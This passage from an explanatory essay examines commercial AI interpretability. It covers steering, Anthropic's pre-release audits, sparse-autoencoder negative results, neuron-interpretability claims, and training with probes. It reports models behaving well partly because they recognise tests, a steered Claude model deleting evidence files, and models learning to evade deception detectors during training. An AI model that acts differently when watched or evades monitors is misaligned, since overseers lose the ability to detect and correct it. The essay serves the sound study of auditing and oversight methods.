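Very weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores in their tests, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the gain. This fits the overlap in the refund example better than the idea that any disturbance harms a model. Side effects also depend on the input. When Yang and colleagues steered the smaller Gemma model by difference of means, its grade for answering the instruction fell by 0.27 points on English prompts and by 0.61 on prompts in four other languages, although the concept came through about as strongly. A company that tested only in English would miss the larger drop. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also reviews earlier work in which adding the direction for some concepts made the behaviour rarer.

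Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage". This damage makes steering less useful in a product, but they still value it in research because it tests whether a feature causes the behaviour its label suggests.

### Steering as an audit

Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, apply difference of means to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automatic process takes a plain-language description of a trait and produces one group of responses that show the trait and another that don't. The difference between their average activations is the persona vector. Subtracting this vector from the activations while the model runs suppresses the trait, which could correct an unwanted change after fine-tuning. Developers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations lie along the vector, without changing them. If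 AxBench's results carry over to character traits, monitoring should be more reliable than steering, because difference of means detected concepts very well in AxBench but steered rather poorly.

Anthropic has also used steering to audit its models before release. A probe can only show that a model has probably recognised a test. Steering can help auditors find out whether this recognition changes the model's behaviour, because they can weaken the recognition and see whether the model acts differently.

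Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, describes such an experiment. The auditors gave the model 100 artificial scenarios in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. It misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The auditors then chose 14 directions that might represent this suspicion. Ten were autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and the other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. The auditors steered against one direction at a time, at every token.

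Steering with any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it start misbehaving, in at most 8 or 9% of the scenarios. In one scenario, an AI assistant had been leaking a company's techniques to students and had a chance to delete the files before an inspection. The unsteered model emphatically refused, but with the testing direction suppressed, it did its routine work and deleted the files. The unsteered model hadn't mentioned a test in this scenario, which suggests that suspicion of being tested can affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its writing.

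Steering might have made the model misbehave simply by damaging it, so the auditors also steered along ten random features. These reduced the model's talk of tests by a smaller amount and produced no misbehaviour. The random features matched the strength of the ten chosen features, but Anthropic didn't adjust the four prompt-based directions to match, so the control is weaker for those four, including the one that led to the deleted files. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning when it deleted the files. It also says that a direction could mix suspicion of tests with ethical behaviour, that the auditors set the strengths by trial and error, and that they left out garbled replies.

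Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in a set of scenarios about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero in a set about financial crime. Even when steered with the most effective direction, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios without steering. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that its training also brought real improvement.

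Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its finding that suppressing awareness of tests led to modest increases in some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how it spots misuse anywhere, in which case steering removed a safeguard that also works in real use. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right. The question is becoming more pressing because Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

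### When control is also evidence

Customers and auditors judge steering by different results. A customer wants the requested behaviour with little damage elsewhere, and for most requests a prompt is an easier way to get it. This advantage of prompting matters much less to an auditor. Adding "this is not a test" to a prompt may make the model more likely to treat the situation as a test, and the model can process the sentence without treating it as true. Steering changes the activations directly and doesn't depend on the model accepting any statement. The auditor can also accept some loss of mathematical ability, since nobody will use the model while it is steered, as long as equally strong steering in a random direction doesn't cause the same misbehaviour.

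Steering that gives a customer what they want can sometimes mislead an auditor. All of Anthropic's 14 steering directions reduced how often the model mentioned tests, but only some changed how it acted. A company that just wanted its chatbot to stop mentioning tests would have been satisfied with any of the 14. Mowshowitz reads the Opus 4.6 results as showing that steering reduced what the model wrote about tests but, at least by some measures, did little to its unspoken awareness of them. Steering of this kind can remove a warning sign and leave its cause in place, which is a serious risk if a developer uses it to make a model look more honest.

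The same steering intervention can be both a safety tool and a product feature when it acts on the cause of a behaviour and leaves the rest of the model alone. Goodfire's Dan Balsam gave an example in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. When a user says that one person in a group has had four drinks and the others eight each, and asks whether the one who had four should therefore drive, models reliably say yes. One of Goodfire's researchers found that the mistake came from a single neuron, whose activation rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Steering the neuron upwards corrected the answer, reportedly without affecting anything else. This would give customers a safer answer and show auditors why the model had been wrong.

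To rely on that explanation, the auditor would need to see the same correction on differently worded questions, a larger effect with stronger steering, no such effect from other neurons, and a broad check for side effects. The customer would also benefit from some of this work, especially the check for side effects, but has little reason to pay for experiments on neurons that don't fix the problem. The result of Anthropic's audit was informative because of the random features, which did nothing to improve the model.

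## Does selling interpretability reward impressive demonstrations over careful testing?

Controls such as Anthropic's random features take time, and customers rarely ask for them. Critics of commercial interpretability worry that companies selling it might keep producing striking examples and put off testing how much those examples prove. An investor can judge an example in a few minutes, but it may take months to find out whether the method behind it beats a simpler one, whether the part of the model it identifies causes the behaviour, and whether anybody else can get the same result. If any answer is no, a company that sells the method is worth less.

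Golden Gate Claude shows that a demonstration can reach the public sooner than a careful test. Anthropic put the model online two days after publishing the research behind it, so that people could see the impact of interpretability work, and called the change to the model "precise, surgical". The AxBench comparison of steering methods, which prompting won easily, came out the following year.

### Testing a claim about one neuron

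Suppose a company announces that one neuron in a language model detects harmful requests. Its evidence is the 20 requests that activated the neuron most strongly, all of which are harmful.

An outsider needs to know how the company found the neuron. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, has 307,200 neurons. Suppose a researcher gives the model eight harmful requests and eight harmless ones, then looks for a neuron whose activation is above its median for every harmful request and below it for every harmless one. A neuron unrelated to harm has an even chance of being above or below its median on each request, so its chance of matching all 16 is 1 in 65,536. A search through all 307,200 neurons would find about five matches by luck. The researcher therefore has to choose the neuron and define "harmful" before testing them on new requests.

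The new requests should cover the neuron's whole range of activation, because an explanation of the neuron looks most accurate at its strongest activations. They should also include harmless requests that look harmful. If the neuron fires when a programmer asks how to kill a frozen process, it may be detecting violent words rather than harmful requests.

A careful test would also check whether other methods work as well. A list of suspicious words might do as well as the neuron, and so might an ordinary probe or a second model that reads the request. Another useful comparison is a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. On some common automatic measures, autoencoders trained on such networks can score about as well as those trained on real ones, so a good score alone doesn't show that a method has found something the model learned.

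None of this shows whether the neuron affects the model's behaviour. To find out, a researcher can switch it off and see whether the model stops refusing harmful requests, then do the same with randomly chosen neurons that are about as active. If switching it off changes nothing, the neuron may still play a role, because the model may carry the same information in several places. Someone outside the company should also be able to repeat the work, preferably on disguised requests and in other languages, with a record of the neurons the company tried and dropped.

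### Google DeepMind's negative result

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran this kind of test on its own tools. In 2024 it had released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Making them took over a fifth of the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3. In March 2025 the team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which describes its attempt to use autoencoders to recognise harmful intent in users' requests.

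The researchers trained probes on one collection of requests and tested them on other kinds, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. This test should have favored autoencoders. An ordinary probe can use every activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few autoencoder features has to rely on something closer to concepts, which ought to carry over better to unfamiliar requests.

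The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe that used the single best autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar requests, but it was clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. The team suspected that its autoencoders had seen too little chat, and training them on conversations closed about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on activations that an autoencoder had rebuilt, which suggests that the autoencoder loses information the probe needs.

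One task is weak evidence against a whole method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two members of the DeepMind team, covered 113 classification datasets. It included the conditions in which autoencoders seemed most likely to help: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. With this many datasets, any method will come first on some of them by chance, so the researchers simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on a validation set for each dataset. They then scored that choice on separate test data. Adding autoencoder probes to the practitioner's five standard methods brought no consistent improvement.

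The same researchers also describe some early successes that didn't last. Autoencoders looked good at exposing mislabelled data and misleading patterns, until simple methods without them gave similar results. Anyone who had stopped before making that comparison would still have had a good demonstration to show.

DeepMind's team responded by giving fundamental autoencoder research lower priority, and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. The team did not call autoencoders useless, and in December 2025 DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a larger set of tools for the Gemma 3 models. Later work has mostly narrowed the negative result rather than overturned it. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that autoencoders are poor at acting on concepts researchers can already name, but useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. A probe can't discover such concepts, because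 somebody has to choose which concept it looks for first.

Google DeepMind published evidence against autoencoders, a method in which it had invested heavily. This is good evidence that businesses can publish negative results, but weak evidence about businesses that sell interpretability, because Google doesn't sell autoencoders. Its interpretability team is a cost, and the company saves money if the team drops a method that doesn't work. A startup whose main product depended on autoencoders would have had much more to lose by publishing the same results.

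Goodfire has also published some slow, unglamorous work. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies an Anthropic method to a case where the right answer was already known, which is a sensible way to check a tool. This kind of check is easier for a company to run on another company's method than on its own.

### The Alzheimer's biomarkers

Goodfire had more at stake in the finding that it and Prima Mente announced in January 2026. Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, reads fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood, along with the chemical marks on them, and can predict whether a person has Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire's researchers looked inside the model for the patterns behind the prediction and found that the most important was fragment length. Cancer researchers already use fragment length, but according to Goodfire nobody had reported it as a sign of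 Alzheimer's.

The researchers then built a simple classifier from fragment lengths, without the large model. They reported that it generalized to a separate group of patients better than classifiers built on other kinds of biomarker. This is a strength of the work because ordinary statistics can test the hypothesis that came from interpretability, even for readers who don't trust the interpretability itself.

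Goodfire soon made the result part of its pitch. The news site SV Daily ran the company's February funding announcement under the headline *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), although the round was for $150 million. In the announcement, Goodfire called the biomarkers "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, and used them as its main example of success in scientific discovery. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes the class of biomarkers as a clean curve among the model's activations.

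The published evidence comes from Goodfire and its partner, and there appears to be no independent replication yet. An outside group could check whether any difference in DNA fragment lengths between patients and healthy people comes from how clinics handled the blood samples, since the lengths can change while a sample waits to be processed. Testing a second group of patients reduces this risk, unless the clinics handled both groups' samples in the same way. Doctors would also want to know whether fragment length distinguishes Alzheimer's from other dementias and whether it adds anything to existing blood tests, one of which American regulators cleared in 2025.

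Goodfire claims that the model relies on fragment length and that fragment length is a sign of Alzheimer's. If the lengths turned out to reflect sample handling, the second claim would fail, but the first could still be right. Interpretability would then have been valuable for exposing a model that had learned the wrong thing. But investors would probably count it as a failure, because the company had presented the finding as new biology.

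Customers will eventually demand proof. Hospitals, for example, won't keep buying a diagnostic test because of an attractive curve. But the investors paid before such proof existed, as venture investors generally do.

### "Already clean"

In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published a claim about neural networks in general that drew far more attention. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field gave up on studying individual neurons too early. Its best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers, including Cammarata, took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape.

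Anyone can check the new reading's predictions. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

Cammarata's stronger evidence is an experiment with InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of room forced small networks to pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, the smaller versions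 should have done this more. He found that their neurons covered broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. He has put the retrained network online for others to browse.

The figures that travelled furthest were about language models, and they don't measure the same thing.

| Figure | Model | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Interpretable neurons, by the most generous automatic measure in an OpenAI study |
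| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 neurons | Neurons with one main meaning |
| Roughly 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron "poles" with one main job, often with small related offshoots |

A pole is one side of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with a different function on each side can still count as two clean poles. The 1.7% comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. Willison's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how OpenAI used GPT-4 to analyse the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron, then tried to predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. A neuron could fail because it had no single meaning, because GPT-4 described it badly, or because the description was too vague to predict activations from.

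The two GPT-2 figures are the most useful pair because the model didn't change, so newer, cleaner models can't explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%. Sampling error is also too small to explain it, at about 4 percentage points either way for 500 neurons. The rise must come from better tools, an easier question, or both, but the figures can't separate these causes. Researchers could separate them by repeating the 2023 scoring on the same neurons with today's AI tools.

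Cammarata is open about much of this. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit preliminary, and he explains that the percentage depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing. He had removed the figure from a draft but put it back because early reviewers "felt unanchored" without one. These reviewers weren't customers, but their wish for a quick number still affected what he published.

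### Acclaim and doubt

Mowshowitz collected the reactions. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought people might remember the work as "a major moment in scientific history". Dean W. Ball, also at OpenAI, suggested the day might have been one of the most important in the history of deep learning. Ball was more careful in a longer piece, Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he warned that Cammarata might well be wrong, or be right about the neurons and wrong about what follows from them. Another commentator noticed that the loudest praise came from OpenAI staff who didn't work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers mostly thought the essay was fine.

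Mowshowitz thinks the essay is solid and important but overstated in some ways. He points out that nobody has shown a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%, and he doesn't think the essay means researchers will soon solve interpretability, let alone alignment.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the example neurons still seem to him to have more than one. He also objects that even a perfect catalogue of neurons could miss a dangerous plan. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to such a plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and neither neuron's description would reveal it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of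 MIT Technology Review's report, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. The summary also mentions that Cammarata thinks some readers have taken his claims too far and accepts that combinations of neurons remain an open question.

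The slower work followed within weeks. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote at Goodfire, reports experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those subnetworks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. Its predictions were 95% accurate when the comparison passages were random text. That is an easy test, because it's easy to guess that a Colorado neuron won't fire on a recipe. A passage about Utah would test the description better.

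The simulation by Tigges and colleagues is a harder test. They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its written description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They also compared neurons with random directions in the model's activations, and they concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. In their abstract, they attribute one dominant function to a majority of neurons and don't repeat the 90% figure.

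Outsiders had begun to test the claims before the end of November. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Goodfire's model had kept 7.8% of the neurons in its active subnetworks. The Gemma 3 models, which don't use subnetworks of this kind, needed 37.9% at the smallest size and 21.5% at the largest. The share falls as models grow, which favours Cammarata's view, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Anyone trying to understand a single prediction therefore has more neurons to examine in a larger model, even if each one is clear.

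*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is more favourable. Shone and Dunlap both worked at Anthropic, Shone through its fellowship programme, and Anthropic owns shares in Goodfire. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the name John both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Much of the argument over the 90% is about whether to count the two unrelated subjects that activate a neuron like this or the single concept it adds to the output.

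### How much of this is due to profit?

The essay itself contains good evidence that profit isn't the whole cause. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. They published it the following year with colleagues at OpenAI, which wasn't selling interpretability. The circuit seemed to show a model storing a car concept among neurons for dogs. Cammarata now writes that it was the only such circuit they showed, and the only one he saw. If his new reading is right, one memorable example misdirected much of the field for years, and investors played no part in that.

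Academic research has had similar trouble. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision, were popular in peer-reviewed work for years. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some widely used methods produced much the same picture after the researchers had randomised the model's parameters, so those pictures couldn't have been explaining what the model had learned. Complaints about weak baselines persist. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford-hosted set of notes on satirical verses about the field, repeats the general criticism that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

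Universities hire and promote people for new findings, and a nonprofit has to show its funders results before the next grant. Independent review does not reliably protect the field. DeepMind's team announced its negative result in a blog post, and Goodfire, the Anthropic researchers and the anonymous tester of 23 models also published on websites with no formal peer review. Conference reviewers usually read a paper without rerunning its experiments, so they might not have caught the problems either.

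Profit does affect who gains from finding a mistake. An academic can build a reputation by showing that a popular method fails, and Kantamneni and colleagues did their work partly at a university. A startup employee who shows that the company's main method fails may damage its next funding round and the value of his own shares. Cammarata's essay is only a partial exception. It undermines the case for autoencoders, on which Goodfire built its first steering product, but Goodfire had already withdrawn that product, and the essay points towards the company's new line of research.

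Critics also say that companies' research pages double as advertising, and this is plainly true of some of them. Goodfire's page for *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* has links to its products and an invitation to talk to its team. The month the page appeared, The Information reported that OpenAI had looked at buying Goodfire. Nothing suggests that the neuron research prompted OpenAI's interest, and Goodfire had reached its $1.25 billion valuation long before. Still, a result that makes interpretability look nearly solved is worth money to a company that sells it, because it helps with both sales and recruitment. University press offices exaggerate too, but universities seldom sell the methods they describe. Advertising can also contain good evidence. Although neither helps sell its products, Goodfire's page includes a comparison with random directions and an admission that some neurons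 have several meanings.

Customers can run their own tests. A company can check whether a simple prompt would have done the same job as the product it bought, and it can test the product on data it withheld from the supplier. A drug company can repeat a biomarker study before spending far more on a trial. These tests may be stricter than any a journal would ask for, but customers have no duty to publish them and may prefer to hide failures from competitors.

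The neuron claims were quickly tested in public because Gemma, Llama and Qwen are open-weight models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but regrets that nobody outside the large laboratories can tell whether it applies to the laboratories' private models. Similarly, if Goodfire reports a striking result on a customer's own model, only Goodfire and the customer can check it, and both may be happy not to.

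## Does using interpretability to train models weaken it as a safety check?

An outside auditor with full access to a customer's model could still reach the wrong conclusion if the customer had used the auditor's own methods to train it. So far, developers have mostly trained models based on their outputs rather than their internals, which is one reason to hope that examining the internals will reveal problems that don't show in the outputs. Goodfire wants to use interpretability during training as well, and critics fear that this will make the same tools unreliable for detecting deception.

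### Choosing what a model learns

In ordinary training, software runs an example through the model, measures the error in its predictions and calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce that error. A developer can apply the whole update or throw the example away, but can't keep some of what the example teaches and discard the rest. In a February 2026 Goodfire essay on intentional design, Tom McGrath describes current practice as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again.

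His example is a text in which a model does simple maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths, and also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire computes the gradient for the model's activations and compares it with each direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. If g is the gradient at one token, dᵢ the direction of feature i and fᵢ how active that feature is, then

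scoreᵢ = average over all tokens of fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

A large score means the update would change the feature a lot. The features have labels, so the developer gets a readable list of what the example would teach. In the pirate case, the list included maths and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So", which nobody had meant to teach.

The developer could then keep the maths and drop the pirate speech, or even use the pirate texts to train the model not to talk that way. McGrath admits that other methods could solve this toy problem, such as training on pairs of pirate and ordinary solutions. Those methods need extra data, whereas his would work on each example as it comes. He imagines a language model that follows a written set of principles, checks every training example and selects what the model being trained should learn from it.

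Seeing what an update would teach a model could be valuable for safety. When Owain Evans's group trained a model on insecure code, the model also learned to praise Hitler, which nobody could have inferred from the code. A developer who saw that an update would strengthen features for malice could keep the coding skill and reject the rest. But developers can reject only what they can identify from the feature labels, and autoencoders miss part of what a model computes. McGrath calls his way of splitting up the gradient "somewhat hacky" and thinks intentional design will need much better methods.

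The obvious way to reject a lesson is to subtract it. If d is the pirate direction, with length 1, the developer replaces the gradient g with

g − (g · d) d

Suppose the pirate direction d is (1, 0, 0) and the gradient g is (0.6, 0.5, 0.2). Removing the part of g along d leaves (0, 0.5, 0.2), so the update no longer moves the model along the pirate direction. But the training text still contains pirate words, and the model is still penalised for failing to predict them. Later updates will therefore make those words more likely in other ways, perhaps through the second neuron. After enough steps the model talks like a pirate again, using directions that the label doesn't cover. A monitor that watches only the original direction might then show nothing unusual.

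McGrath's principle is therefore "not fighting backprop", short for backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient. As The Cognitive Revolution summarises it, a technique has to change what training rewards, so that the model doesn't need to learn the unwanted lesson. McGrath lists preventative steering as one inspiration. An engineer steers the model towards pirate speech during training, so it already predicts the pirate words and the remaining errors are mostly about maths. Once the engineer switches the steering off after training, the model should do maths in ordinary English. McGrath doesn't say which algorithm Goodfire would use on the pirate text, but he reports that some of Goodfire's ways of altering the gradient have held up in experiments so far.

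### A lower reading has two explanations

The main objection is that training against a detector can hide a behaviour without removing it. Suppose that a model deceives its users in 100 of 1,000 test conversations, and that a probe flags 90 of those conversations and no others. The developer then penalises the model during training whenever the probe flags it, and afterwards the probe flags only 10 of 1,000 test conversations.

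If the probe still detects 90% of deception, the true rate has fallen to about 1.1%. But the model may still deceive users in 100 conversations, with its activations changed so that the probe detects only 10% of them. Anything in between is possible too, such as a true rate of 5% and a detection rate of 20%. The developer sees only the product:

observed rate = true rate × detection rate

and one observed number can't determine two unknown ones.

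To tell whether training has mostly removed deception or only made it harder to detect, the developer needs a held-out check, an interpretability method kept out of training to provide an independent test of the finished model. If this method detects 80% of deception and training hasn't affected it, it will flag about 0.9% of conversations when the deception has nearly gone, and 8% when 10% of conversations are still deceptive. But if the check relies on the same patterns in the activations as the probe used in training, training may weaken it too. If its detection rate fell to 20%, it would flag only 2% of conversations when 10% were deceptive, and the developer could easily take this as confirmation that the training had worked.

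Behavioural tests could answer this question for most faults, but not for strategic deception. In experiments, models trained against a detector have sometimes learned to evade it. McGrath agrees that naive versions of training with interpretability "suffer from exactly this problem", but says that versions with fairly simple changes have kept working under a lot of training.

### The hallucination experiment

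Goodfire's main evidence for this claim is an experiment described in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to reduce false claims in long factual answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google open-weight model with 12 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Scoring factual claims normally takes a lot of work because somebody has to look each one up, so the researchers wanted to use probes to do the scoring.

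To train the probes, the researchers had Gemma answer about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out nearly 5 million checkable claims from the answers and looked them up on the web. It found support for 65% of the claims, marked 23% as unsupported and left the rest undecided.

The finished system has four probes. The first finds where each claim begins and ends, and the second estimates the probability that the claim is false. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the system returns the passage to Gemma, which must keep, correct or withdraw the claim. The third probe then scores corrections, and the fourth scores withdrawals. Before training, when Gemma tried to correct a claim that Gemini had marked as unsupported, it succeeded only about 15% of the time.

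The reward came mainly from the probes' scores. A copy of Gemma also checked that each response was readable and specific, so that gibberish or a vague apology would get little reward. The most important precaution was to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text, rather than on the model being trained. The new model could therefore raise its score only by writing different text, not by changing its activations alone. The researchers hoped that it would be easier for the model to become accurate than to write false text that still scored well on the probes.

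Training ran for 360 steps. Scoring the first 300 steps cost about $3,800 in computing. Having Gemini look everything up would have cost roughly $344,000. The averages below come from three runs on 999 questions held out of training.

| System | False claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
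| The same, without counting the claims it put right | 7.4 | 58% |

Training alone made the model only 10% less likely to hallucinate. The rest of Goodfire's headline 58% reduction depends on running the probes while the model writes. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's shorter account of the work, reports that inserting corrections reduced false claims by 24.9% even in a model without this training, apparently because the model became more careful after seeing itself corrected. The 58% figure also comes from a setup in which the model writes 32 corrections for each flagged claim and keeps the best. With only one correction per claim, the total reduction calculated from the per-run figures is about 31% for the original Gemma and 57% for the trained model, so training made a large difference to the complete system.

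Other training methods did worse. Fine-tuning Gemma on the data used for the reward probes reduced false claims by 39% in the complete system. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers rewarded Gemma according to its own written verdicts, and it began to hallucinate more. Gemma's activations evidently held useful information that was missing from its written output. This is the best argument for training with internals.

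The side effects were mostly small. The trained model made as many claims as before, so it hadn't just become vaguer, and it lost at most two percentage points on any of ten standard tests. But when the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the trained model almost never kept it, while the original Gemma did so between 29% and 44% of the time. The reward gave credit only for corrections and withdrawals. In one answer about a Supreme Court case, the model made a good correction, then wrongly wrote that it had never heard of the case and kept retracting its own statements. About 3% of answers broke down like this.

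### Did the probes survive?

McGrath calls it surprising that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. The per-run figures support this finding, since the probes flagged 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's. However, Prasad and colleagues had trained the model only against the two probes that score corrections and withdrawals, not against those that find hallucinations. They tested those two by using them to choose the best of 32 responses, with the probes reading either the original Gemma or the trained model. Gemini judged almost the same share of the chosen responses successful in both cases.

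Neither result is very surprising, because the probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the model had nothing to gain from changing its own activations. It might instead have learned to write text that fooled the probes. Only an outside judge can rule this out, and the researchers used Gemini. Gemini judged that Gemma dealt properly with 17% of correctly flagged false claims before training and 52% afterwards, so Gemma had learned at least some of what the researchers wanted. But Gemini also supplied the labels for training the probes, so any consistent mistake in its judgments could look like a success. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

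Gemini could act as a held-out check because anybody can look up the facts of a court case. The experiment therefore shows that training with probes can work where an independent check already exists. The critics are mainly worried about cases where interpretability is the independent check, such as finding out whether a model has a hidden objective, which nobody can look up.

The study also covered only one fairly small model. None of the runs in the full results took the reward from the trained model's own activations, so the results don't show how much using a frozen copy helped. Prasad and colleagues accept that the model might learn to evade the probes with further training. Goodfire describes the fact that the probes still worked after training as "only a first data point", though an encouraging one for using interpretability to test finished models.

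### Separate tools for training and testing

McGrath's main answer to the objection is to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. Tools for training have to use little compute because they run on every example, but a test before release happens once and can take much longer. He suggests using autoencoders and similar methods in training, and reserving activation oracles and AI agents for the test. An activation oracle is a language model that answers plain-language questions about another model's activations. The agents would investigate the model at length, and most of his optimism comes from how good he expects them to become.

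He also points out the weakness of this plan in a footnote. The most successful interpretability tools so far all rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts. If training pushes a model towards representations that break this assumption, all of those tools could fail together, much like the held-out check whose detection rate fell to 20%. He has more hope for activation oracles because they can recognise a wider range of patterns. However, an oracle may produce a plausible answer based on the conversation rather than the activations. One test would be to plant a hidden objective in a model, train the model against a probe for it, and see whether the oracle still detects it.

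Even a good check can end up influencing training. If it finds deception, the developer will revise the model and test it again. Suppose ten successive versions are all equally deceptive, and the check has an independent 10% chance of missing the deception in each. The chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the developer releases that version, the check has in effect become part of the training, even though the training code never used it. Outsiders could prevent this by withholding some tests from the developer or limiting the number of attempts.

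McGrath calls all these solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run. This is the clearest limit he sets on intentional design in the essay.

### Nanda's defence of the research

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued later that month that people should study these methods, although he doesn't know whether frontier developers should ever use them. He considers this a normal area of safety research, and he and researchers at other safety organisations have already worked on it. Good behaviour is hard to specify for unusual situations, and a model's internals may reveal things that its outputs don't, such as whether it behaved well for the right reason or only because it detected that it was being observed.

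Nanda also thinks critics hold interpretability to a special standard. All training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of what the developer wants. By convention, developers may train on a model's behaviour but not on its chain of thought, and few have trained on its internals. He sees no reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but not on internals, and thinks the answer depends on what happens when developers try it.

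He does think some versions are riskier than others. He worries less about a method when the model has an easy, harmless way to do well, because the probe then only has to be harder to evade than the intended lesson is to learn. If evading the probe is the only way to succeed at a task, the probe has to withstand a great deal of pressure from training. Nanda and others found some support for this in experiments on controlling how a model generalises from its training data.

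Nanda is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe, for example every 100 steps. If a model evades a frozen probe, researchers can perhaps train a new one afterwards that finds the same information elsewhere in the model. If the developer retrains the probe each time the model evades it, training may continue until no probe can find the information. Unfortunately, retraining probably also makes the method work better. Someone objected that if a model has moved its representations once in a way that a new probe can still read, it may well keep doing so, and each retraining would then be no riskier than the last. Nanda answered that repeated retraining specifically pushes the model away from representations that a probe can read.

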